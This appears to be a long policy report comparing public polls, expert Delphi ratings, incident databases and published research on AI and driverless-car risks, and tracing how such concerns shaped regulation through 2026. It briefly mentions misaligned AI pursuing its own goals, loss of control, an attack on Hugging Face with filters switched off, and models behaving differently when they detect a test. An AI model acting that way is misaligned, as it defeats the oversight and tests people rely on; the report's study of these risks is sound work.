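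The lists measure different things. Polls and expert rankings mostly cover harms, databases count reported events, and publication counts measure research effort. If job loss is high on the public's list and hallucination (a model producing plausible but false statements) is high on the researchers' list, the two groups don't necessarily disagree, because job loss is a harm and hallucination is a failure mode.

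### Errors that users can see

For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 960 American adults in the summer of 2025 about failure modes as well as harms. They wrote 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso, two for each of 12 failure modes. In one, a cook asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests one that contains nuts. In another, based on a real incident, Waso recommends putting down a dog that has diarrhoea.

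Each participant saw one scenario. Half read the opening situation, such as the request for a recipe, and the failure that followed, then judged how likely the failure was. The other half read only the opening situation and wrote what might go wrong, so their answers show which failures people think of without prompting. Poor output, such as a long-winded reply, appeared in 27.8% of these answers and hallucination in 26.7%. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or developers' questionable collection of data, although both are common in published incidents.

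Li and colleagues suggest that people notice the failures they experience. A user can catch an invented fact but can't tell whether the developer took somebody's writing without permission. People who didn't use AI mentioned data collection more often than users did, perhaps because it was why they avoided AI.

The Carnegie Mellon participants were unusually familiar with generative AI. 93% had used a generative AI tool, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew survey. The recruitment notice mentioned generative AI, which probably attracted people interested in it. Malicious use was nearly absent from their answers, probably more because of the scenarios than because of what the public worries about. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine that they were the user, and few people picture themselves as criminals. In Quinnipiac's poll, more people chose human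 misuse of AI than autonomous agents as their greater concern.

The survey was also unlikely to detect a fear of runaway AI. None of its 12 failure modes is loss of control, and Waso only produces text and images, so it can't break into a computer. The closest scenario has Waso describing a female doctor even after the user has repeatedly asked for a male one. Participants could write whatever they liked, and the researchers added categories for answers that didn't fit, such as over-reliance on AI, so they would have noticed if many people had mentioned runaway AI. But someone imagining a trivia quiz has little reason to bring it up.

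The survey also shows that harms and failure modes are only loosely connected. The recipe scenario and one about a trivia quiz both illustrated a failure of common-sense reasoning, but participants expected bodily injury from the recipe and false beliefs from the quiz. They mostly predicted the same harms whether or not they had read about the failure, so their predictions depended on what the chatbot was for.

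Only about 20 people saw each version of a scenario, so comparisons between scenarios are rough. Experts can also disagree about what went wrong. Four experts checked each scenario, and for three of the 24 scenarios, at least two experts rejected the failure mode the researchers had intended.

### What experts think could be catastrophic

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and may change their answers after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. It covered 24 risks, but experts judged the severity only of those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

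For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. An expert's expected severity is

severity = 1p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅

where each p is the share of points given to that level. Two experts can reach the same score with very different expectations. One who splits the points evenly between levels 3 and 4 gets a score of 3.5 and sees no chance of catastrophe. Another who gives the five levels 10, 10, 20, 40 and 20 points also gets 3.5, but sees a one-in-five chance.

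These were the five most severe risks if companies and governments take no additional measures:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
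| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The order within the table means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. The table also doesn't show where experts would rank runaway AI. The closest category, AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, isn't in the top five, but experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe, which is higher than their figure for false information. The definition of "dangerous capabilities" also covers harm from misaligned systems, as well as from malicious people and ordinary failures, so an expert mainly worried about runaway AI could have rated either category highly.

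All the experts, whatever their specialty, also chose up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), dangerous capabilities (21.6%) and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%). If everyone had made three choices and spread them evenly over the 24 risks, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%. The leading risk got about twice that share, but nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose it, so there is no single expert ranking to compare with the public's worries.

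How the researchers divided up the risks also affected the result. Disinformation and loss of shared reality are closely related. If they had been one category, it could easily have come first, with between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts choosing it, depending on how many had picked both.

The probabilities in the table are beliefs. Waymo's injury rate comes from crashes and miles, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Saeri and colleagues make the same point and warn against combining the figures. Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the chance were exactly 10% for each and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

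1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%

But a single cyberattack by an AI system could belong to several categories. If all 18 risks referred to the same event, the chance would still be only 10%. The researchers didn't ask the experts for a combined probability.

The experts may have been too pessimistic. Many volunteered for the study, they rated the risks they specialised in, and earlier research found that specialists expect extreme outcomes more often than people with a good forecasting record do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. But in one of these tournaments, an event had to cause about 800 million deaths to count as a catastrophe, so much of the gap could come from the definition. The panel finished about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so it couldn't take the attack into account.

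### Asking both groups the same question

Comparing experts from one study with the public from another mixes differences of opinion with differences in question wording. Pew Research Center avoided this by asking both groups the same questions. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, it surveyed 5,410 adults from the public in August 2024. The experts were more than 1,000 people in the United States who had published on AI.

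McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report in *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* that 66% of the public and 70% of experts were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. In both groups, 55% were as concerned about bias. The groups differed more over the loss of human connection, which highly concerned 57% of the public and 37% of experts. They differed most over jobs, which highly concerned 56% of the public and 25% of experts.

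The experts may know more about what AI can't do at work, or they may feel safer. Three-quarters of them expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Not all experts dismiss the danger to jobs. The Delphi panel gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical measures against it.

"Expert" means different things in the two studies. Pew looked for people who work on AI, and only 15% of them were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Saeri and colleagues looked for people who work on its harms. Experts' views also varied by employer. In Pew's survey, 60% of the experts at universities had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

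The gap was especially wide for driving. Of the experts, 51% thought AI would do a better job than people who drive others for a living, compared with 19% of the public. Waymo's injury figures favour the experts' view for the streets where its cars operate. But Pew asked about AI in general, and many respondents may have been thinking of driver-assisted cars.

The specific concerns that McClain and colleagues discuss don't include loss of control, so their results can't show whether the public and experts agree about runaway AI.

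*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares AI practitioners with the public in a smaller, mainly European sample. Loakman and Lin recruited participants through university mailing lists, social media, industry contacts and a site where people swap surveys. After removing practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI too low, they had 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public.

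The public and practitioners were both most likely to hold negative views about AI's effect on the reliability of information. They also largely agreed about which other areas AI was harming. The public was more negative overall, with 83% thinking AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 46% of practitioners.

Because the participants selected themselves, these percentages don't describe Europeans or AI researchers as a whole. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a survey they find on Reddit, and 30% of the public group worked in technology. The similar order of worries is more useful, because Pew found the same concern about information in a random sample. However, Loakman and Lin's "information" category includes both deliberate fakes and hallucinations, and reducing hallucinations doesn't stop propagandists from making fakes.

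### What incident databases count

Anyone can suggest an incident to the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Its entries are based mainly on news articles, and its editors group articles about the same event under one number. AIAAIC, another public collection, also covers controversies about AI and algorithms. The Carnegie Mellon team took many of its scenarios from these two collections, including one about a legal letter that cited nonexistent court cases.

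Both collections depend heavily on what the press reports. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

recorded incidents = events × share of events that somebody reports

Suppose chatbots give a million people bad medical advice and the press reports one case in 100,000. Suppose also that delivery robots injure 20 people and the press reports half the cases. Each problem would add ten incidents to the database, although the chatbots had affected 50,000 times as many people. Reporters also lose interest in a failure once it becomes familiar, so the number of recorded incidents can fall while the problem grows.

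Some failures go unnoticed until a company looks for them, as one of the Claude break-ins did for about seven months. No database that relied on public reports could have included it during that time. Driverless cars are easier to monitor, because a crash leaves damage and often a police report, and Waymo publishes the miles its cars have driven. Incident databases have no comparable figure for how many conversations or tasks went well, so they can't provide a failure rate.

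Gradual harms hardly appear in incident records. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that about half of Americans expect AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and forming meaningful relationships, but such a decline would have no specific date to record.

An earlier analysis of publicly reported incidents, which Li and colleagues summarise, found that the most common failures were in how people use AI, such as malicious use and lawyers submitting a chatbot's work without checking it. Failures from a model's development and testing, such as hallucination, affected users more often than any other type. Physical harm was the rarest type of harm.

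Participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey also rated failures of use as the most likely to happen. Li and colleagues suggest that participants may have learned about these failures from the news. If so, the public and the databases agree because both rely on the same news coverage, and their agreement is weak evidence that these failures are the most common.

### What safety researchers publish

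*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) measures research effort by counting papers. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five large AI companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 1,178 (one in eight) were about safety and reliability. The researchers used an OpenAI model to help select these papers and sort them into eight subcategories. They also searched titles and abstracts for words related to uses such as medicine and finance, and to problems such as misinformation.

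One study found that companies' research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while problems that appear in use, such as bias, received less attention. It also found gaps in research on hallucination, misinformation and copyright. The failures users notice most are therefore poorly represented in the research on deployed systems.

Companies may still be working on those failures, because they revise their models in response to users' complaints and may not write a paper about it. Outside researchers might want to study the same failures but can't, because the companies hold the records of users' conversations with the models. A keyword search also misses papers that describe a problem in different words.

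The number of alignment papers is a poor measure of research on runaway AI. The study counts any adjustment of a model after its initial training as alignment, including training on people's ratings of its answers. Companies use such methods to make chatbots helpful and polite as well as to keep them under control. So even if alignment papers make up a large share of research, that doesn't show that fear of runaway AI has taken over the field.

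In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and also found a broad field, with a great deal of work on practical problems in existing systems. Examples include robustness against deliberately misleading inputs and interpretability, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. This is compatible with the gap in research on deployed systems, because researchers can study such problems in a laboratory without seeing how customers use the product.

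The count of 1,178 papers stops in March 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, so it can't show whether the incidents of 2026 have changed what researchers study. It also leaves out most research on driverless cars, because it covers only generative AI.

### The four lists side by side

In the table, the percentages of worried people come from McClain and colleagues, and the chances of catastrophe come from Saeri and colleagues. The incidents column is based on the analysis that Li and colleagues summarise, and the last column is based mainly on *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

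| Subject | Public | Experts | Reported incidents | Published research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 66% highly worried | 70% highly worried; among the five most severe risks | Hallucination belongs to the type that most often affects users | Gaps in work on deployed systems |
| Deliberate misuse | Hacking leads ABC's list, but chatbot users rarely mention misuse | Weapons and cyberattacks are the most frequent top concern | Common | Partly covered by tests before release |
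| Job loss | 56% highly worried | 25% highly worried | Hard to record as an event | Outside a count of technical work |
| Bias | 55% highly worried | 55% highly worried | Included under poor data | Declining attention from companies |
| Use of people's data | Most worry about misuse, but chatbot users rarely mention collection | 60% highly worried about misuse | Questionable collection is common | Gaps in work on copyright |
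| Loss of control | About a third strongly worried about extinction or a threat to survival | About a 17% chance that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe | No category in the taxonomy | Part of alignment |

The agreement about false information is well supported. It appears when Pew asks both groups the same question, in Loakman and Lin's survey, and in chatbot users' open-ended answers. The evidence for agreement about bias is weaker, because it comes from one survey and "bias" can mean anything from an unfair loan decision to a politically slanted answer.

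Question wording explains most of the apparent contradiction in the public's views on misuse and personal data. People who read a list that includes hacking or data misuse say they are worried about it, while those asked what could go wrong as they plan dinner mention things like a bad recipe. Wording explains the disagreement about jobs less easily, because Pew used the same wording for the public and experts and found a 31-point gap.

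Loss of control can't be compared across all four lists. Pollsters usually ask about extinction, the Delphi panel rated misaligned goals, and the publication count combines research on control with ordinary product improvement. The incident taxonomy has no category for loss of control. Its users might have to file the attack on Hugging Face under "failure of safety guardrails", even though OpenAI had switched off the filters on purpose. The missing category is therefore not evidence that the fear is unfounded. A better comparison would need a category for systems that act outside their instructions, and pollsters and experts would have to use it too.

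The public and the experts agree more clearly about who should deal with the risks. When Li and colleagues asked this as an open question, 48.9% of participants named governments and regulators and 46.7% named AI companies. The Delphi panel also gave the most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. But in Pew's survey, 62% of the public and 53% of the experts had little or no confidence that the American government would regulate AI effectively.

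## Has public fear changed the law, and have the laws changed research?

Lawmakers and regulators have written many rules for driverless cars and AI since 2021. Public fear changed research through those rules only if frightened voters influenced the officials, and the rules then led researchers to do work they would not have done anyway. Documents from the time can show either link. Without such documents, a link is likely if it explains the timing and content better than the alternatives do, and unproven if it doesn't.

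### America's crash reports

In June 2021 NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless and driver-assisted vehicles. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Until then it had learned of crashes from limited and inconsistent sources, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) explains. PBS's *U.S. agency orders automated vehicle makers to report crashes* reports that NHTSA had sent special teams to 31 crashes of driver-assisted vehicles since June 2016.

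Those crashes explain the order well, and public fear played at most a supporting part. NHTSA's acting head said the data would "help instill public confidence" in federal oversight, according to Roads & Bridges. Safety campaigners welcomed the order as a step towards both safety and "future acceptance" in a letter published by the Center for Auto Safety (2021). Both treated public confidence as a benefit of the reports, not as the reason for requiring them, so the link between fear and the order is unproven.

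Later versions of the order didn't follow public opinion. In spring 2023, a few months after AAA's measure of fear jumped to 68%, NHTSA made some changes that industry had asked for. A third amendment took effect in June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes it as keeping the order's structure but significantly easing some duties.

Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days, up from one day in 2021, to report a crash that kills somebody, sends somebody to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. The rule applies if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. For driverless vehicles, companies must also report within five days any crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and they report many minor crashes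 monthly. A company that breaks the rules risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

The order has affected research, because researchers use these reports. Waymo bases its comparison with human drivers on them. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding, of the University of Central Florida, used such reports in 2024 and found that crashes of self-driving vehicles were relatively common at dawn, at dusk and during turns.

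The reports are still a poor guide to failure modes. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Researchers looking for causes need these items most. Companies also don't have to report how far their fleets have driven, so researchers can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. NHTSA warns that several companies may report the same crash.

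### Permits and humans on board

The effect of public fear is easier to distinguish from the effect of incidents in California's treatment of Cruise than in the federal order. In August 2023 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their taxi services in San Francisco, after hours of public comment and over the objections of city officials. That October the state's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the dragging of a pedestrian and Cruise's incomplete account of it. Waymo kept its permits, which would be hard to explain if the officials had been acting on a general fear of driverless cars.

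Support for bills that require a human on board driverless vehicles comes from both fear of injury and fear for jobs. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. The Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, supported them on both grounds. Given the union's involvement, fear for jobs probably influenced the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both bills, arguing that regulators already had the powers they needed.

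Unions may have had more effect on what Congress left out of its bills on self-driving vehicles. FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) suggests that federal bills in 2017 and 2021 excluded trucks to avoid a dispute over labour. Driverless trucks are now on the roads, and the argument has moved to the states. In *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, Chenoweth (2026) reports public wariness, opposition and lawsuits.

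An older federal rule did more than any of these bills to keep a person in the cab. It requires someone to place warning devices on the road around a broken-down truck, which a driverless truck can't do. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Aurora, a truck company, and Waymo asked in 2023 to use flashing beacons on the cab instead. They submitted studies in which drivers reacted similarly to the beacons and the usual devices. The Biden administration refused but announced its own study. In October 2025 Aurora won a limited waiver, on condition that it collect data on how well the beacons work.

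The rule clearly led to research, but fear of driverless trucks played no part in its creation. It was written with drivers of broken-down trucks in mind.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary must write safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. Ministers defended the act by citing crashes caused by human error and the jobs a new industry might create. Some critics thought the standard too vague to test.

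Suppose that drunk, tired, speeding and distracted drivers cover 20% of the miles and cause 60% of the crashes. The other drivers cover 80% of the miles and cause 40% of the crashes, so their crash rate is

0.40 / 0.80 = half the average

A car that crashes 30% less often than the average driver would fail this test. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why comparing a vehicle with a benchmark like Waymo's, which includes dangerous drivers, can't show whether it meets the British standard.

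The link from public fear to the legal standard is unproven. People in surveys want driverless cars to be much safer than today's drivers, and the British government had paid for a public dialogue on the subject. But the standard's wording closely resembles the existing legal test for dangerous driving, in which courts ask what a competent and careful driver would do, so lawyers could have chosen it without consulting a survey.

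### A poll for Congress

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), an American campaign group, published a poll on 9 April, while Congress was debating a new transport bill. Of 2,023 adults interviewed online from 4 to 8 March, 81% were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% said compulsory minimum standards would deal with their worries. The group's president told political leaders to treat the results as "a clear mandate to act".

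In the same poll, 83% of respondents were concerned about large trucks in general and 85% about driverless trucks, which makes the 81% less striking. Strength of feeling differed more, with 54% "very" concerned about driverless trucks and 39% about large trucks in general. Anyone who has thought about sharing a road with a heavy vehicle would probably say they were "concerned".

Campaigners also chose how to present support for their proposals. They reported that 76% of respondents wanted a "vision test" for driverless cars, or 92% "among those with a stated position". The second figure leaves out the roughly 17% of the sample (1 − 0.76/0.92) who stated no position. Another 
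proposal, making companies report crashes to the government, had 78% support, but NHTSA had already required this for almost five years. Respondents may not have known that, and Congress can learn little about which new rules to write from support for an existing one.

The House transport committee released its bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, in May. The 62 to 2 vote reported in Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026) was the committee's, not the full House's. The bill would require the transport department to write a national standard for driverless trucks within two years. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that their trucks were at least as safe as human-driven ones. Trucks carrying certain hazardous materials and vehicles mainly carrying children would need a person on board.

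Some of this resembles what the poll's respondents wanted. The bill would put crash reporting into statute. According to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*, it would also require remote staff who perform the driving task to hold commercial licences and work in the United States. But the poll's influence on the bill is unproven. The truck industry had sought a national framework for years, and a Senate hearing had already revealed that Waymo had remote staff in the Philippines. In addition, the bill covers trucks, while most of the poll's questions about driverless vehicles concerned cars.

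Despite the safety case, opponents of the bill complained that it would allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles, according to Streetsblog USA's *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (2026), though their main objection was to its spending on highways. The full House never voted on it. The existing transport law was due to expire on 11 December, and Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) predicted another extension. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee from January, has said he won't start from scratch.

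The SELF DRIVE Act, a rival bill on self-driving vehicles, is further from what the campaigners want. FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026) reports that the bill would stop states from banning the vehicles and give manufacturers up to 30 days to report a crash. An earlier draft would have required data on the miles that vehicles drove in paid service, which researchers would need to calculate crash rates.

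### What moved the regulators in 2026?

NHTSA tightened and loosened its policy in the same summer. On 8 July it warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Members of Congress then introduced a bill that would require emergency hotlines and ways to keep the vehicles out of emergency scenes. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) presents the government's plan for new safety requirements as a response to mishaps, so incidents again had a visible effect on policy.

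On 30 July NHTSA allowed Amazon's subsidiary Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. A month earlier the agency had dropped a proposed voluntary programme for assessing driverless vehicles, as Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports. A regulator mainly trying to calm the public would not have made either decision.

Public opinion helped to justify one proposed rule. In October NHTSA proposed a standard for cyan lamps that identify a driverless vehicle. It cited a survey in which more than 80% of drivers wanted to be able to recognise such vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026). The lamps would be optional, however, and drivers may want to recognise driverless cars without fearing them.

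### State laws on advanced AI

California's first attempt to regulate the most capable AI models failed despite strong support in some polls. The bill, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have made developers test for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut a model down. Well-known AI researchers supported it, and polls commissioned by groups that favoured regulation found large majorities in favour. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently in its own poll and found 28% for it and 46% against. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was.

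Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law that adopted much of it. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The largest of them must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and all of them must report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic supported the law, while industry groups warned of conflicting rules in different states. The experts clearly influenced the law, but there is no proof that public fear did, since Newsom had rejected the stricter bill when polls showed public support for it.

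The law reflects the fear of runaway AI by making loss of control over a model a reportable incident, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face is the closest example so far of what people fear, but nobody has reported injuries from it. An identical attack might therefore not have to be reported unless it met another part of the definition, such as the one on deceiving a developer.

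New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois enacted an audit law in July 2026, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. The attack probably didn't prompt the bill, because Illinois legislators normally finish their main session in May.

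In other states, rules can weaken even while the public is worried. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, after xAI and the federal Justice Department sued. The privacy group EPIC says the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill on safety plans and incident reports, but he intends to bring it back.

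### Europe's powers and Washington's accord

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators later added rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected that binding rules could hold back European companies, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Its introductory text lists problems with keeping models under human control among those risks.

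The rules survived, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines. Expert warnings and the release of ChatGPT both came before the final agreement, so they probably affected it. Voters' fear might have as well, but the negotiations are not a good test of that.

In the United States, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. It followed the July attack, public warnings from AI executives and several polls showing alarm, all within about ten weeks, and came five weeks before an election. The timing doesn't show which of these, if any, led to the accord.

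### Large majorities, little federal law

Americans had supported stricter rules by wide margins for months, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety. In late September, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) judged that even warnings of a threat to humanity were unlikely to make Congress act before the election.

Much of the argument in Congress has been about whether a federal law should override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports the industry's argument that companies need one national standard. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, but the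 estimate depends on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

Two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought their June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Fiefia objected to the three-year preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

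On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws in force. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes. The election may have shown Trahan that voters wanted stricter rules, but it also gave her party the House, so she no longer needed as many Republican votes there. Her revision alone doesn't show which mattered more.

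### Did voters care?

Between 1% and 56% of voters cared about AI in November, depending on the question. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In an NBC poll in October, 3% named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. But in NBC's exit poll, 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

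These results are compatible. The first two questions required respondents to choose one issue, while the exit poll measured how much a single issue mattered. A voter could call data centres a major factor and still care more about prices. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) points out that the two concerns overlap, because people blame data centres for higher electricity bills. It also concedes that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't.

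Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local votes, by Mills's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, so they don't represent the whole country. Voters also had reasons unrelated to machines escaping control, such as water use and electricity prices. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that people who thought AI did more harm than good also opposed local data centres, but thinking AI is harmful is not the same as fearing runaway AI.

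Evidence from campaign spending is also inconclusive. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that ten of the 17 candidates backed by a group favouring regulation won, compared with 41 of the 48 backed by its opponents, who had supported many candidates in safe seats. Three candidates for Congress had led the writing of state AI laws. The candidates from California and Colorado won, but the one from New York lost his primary in June after opponents of regulation spent $8 million against him.

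Fear of voters may now influence legislators more than it did before the election. But Democrats will have 56 Senate seats and most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Trump could then veto the bill. Public opinion would have to be strong enough in Republican states to overcome both obstacles, or legislators would have to make concessions to the industry.

### What research do the rules call for?

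A rule creates work for researchers when officials need something that nobody can yet measure well. The last column of this table covers the link from the rule to research, whatever led to the rule.

| Rule | What it needs from researchers | Sign of a change in research | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| American crash-reporting order | Comparable crash records | Companies and universities analyse the reports | Shown |
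| Warning devices for trucks | Tests of how drivers react to beacons | Company studies and Aurora's data collection | Shown |
| Planned American standard for driverless vehicles | Driving tests that give the same result each time | A $5 million project to gather data | Shown |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | A crash rate for careful drivers | The government asked for evidence in 2025 | Unproven |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Tests for dangerous abilities and loss of control | Commission contracts worth about €9 million | Shown |
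| California's and New York's AI laws | Incident records and methods of assessing risk | Developers' safety plans, most of them older than the laws | Unproven |

The sums are small. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the American project lasts three years, so it will cost less than $2 million a year. But its subject is close to what engineers need. According to the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA wants to identify the driving skills that need testing, devise objective, repeatable tests for them, and find measures that predict safety as well as record it. Such measures could reveal a problem before it had hurt enough people to affect the crash rate.

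The European Commission's contracts for help with enforcing the AI Act are the clearest case of a law leading to paid research on runaway AI. The act made the Commission responsible for enforcement, and in 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical help, including on loss of control.

California's law is harder to credit with new research. OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for handling dangerous models in 2023, two years before the state required them. The law didn't cause that original work, though it can stop a company from quietly abandoning its plan. The count of generative AI papers described earlier ends too early to show any effect of these laws.

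Audits could have a larger effect, because an auditor needs a standard to judge a company against. Developers don't yet agree on how to test whether a model will stay within its instructions, especially if it behaves differently when it detects a test. Similarly, the transport analyst Marc Scribner told Reason that there was no agreement yet on a suitable performance standard for driverless trucks or how to test it. He sees this as a reason to let manufacturers make their own safety cases. It is also a reason to pay independent researchers to develop the tests, since otherwise the manufacturer will choose both the standard and the evidence.

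## Should research priorities follow public fear?

In 1986 Lee Thomas, head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the risks of different environmental problems. The agency had rarely done this before, because each office concentrated on carrying out particular laws. The staff found that the agency's priorities matched public concern more closely than they matched the staff's own estimates of risk. Funders of research on AI and driverless cars face a similar choice between public concern and expert judgement, often with less data.

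### The agency's 31 problems

In *Unfinished Business* (1987), EPA staff compared 31 problems on four kinds of risk: cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and losses such as damage to materials. They considered only the risk that remained after existing controls, and they ranked the problems separately for each kind of risk.

In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, who had worked on the study, compared its rankings with 1984–1986 opinion polls on 15 problems.

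| Problem | Public's rank | Staff's estimate of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | 1 | Medium to low |
| Chemical plant accidents | 3 | Medium to low |
| Pesticides in food | 7 | High to medium |
| Indoor air pollution | 10 | High for health |
| Global warming | 15 | Low for health, high for nature and welfare |

Allen thought the public lacked some of the information the staff had, but the two groups had also answered different questions. The staff estimated harm to the whole country and left out whether people had chosen a risk, were used to it or could control it. Allen suggested that the public takes a more personal view, but many people in the polls he cited were evidently worried about a danger to others. While 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, only 16% thought there was toxic waste close enough to their homes to threaten their health.

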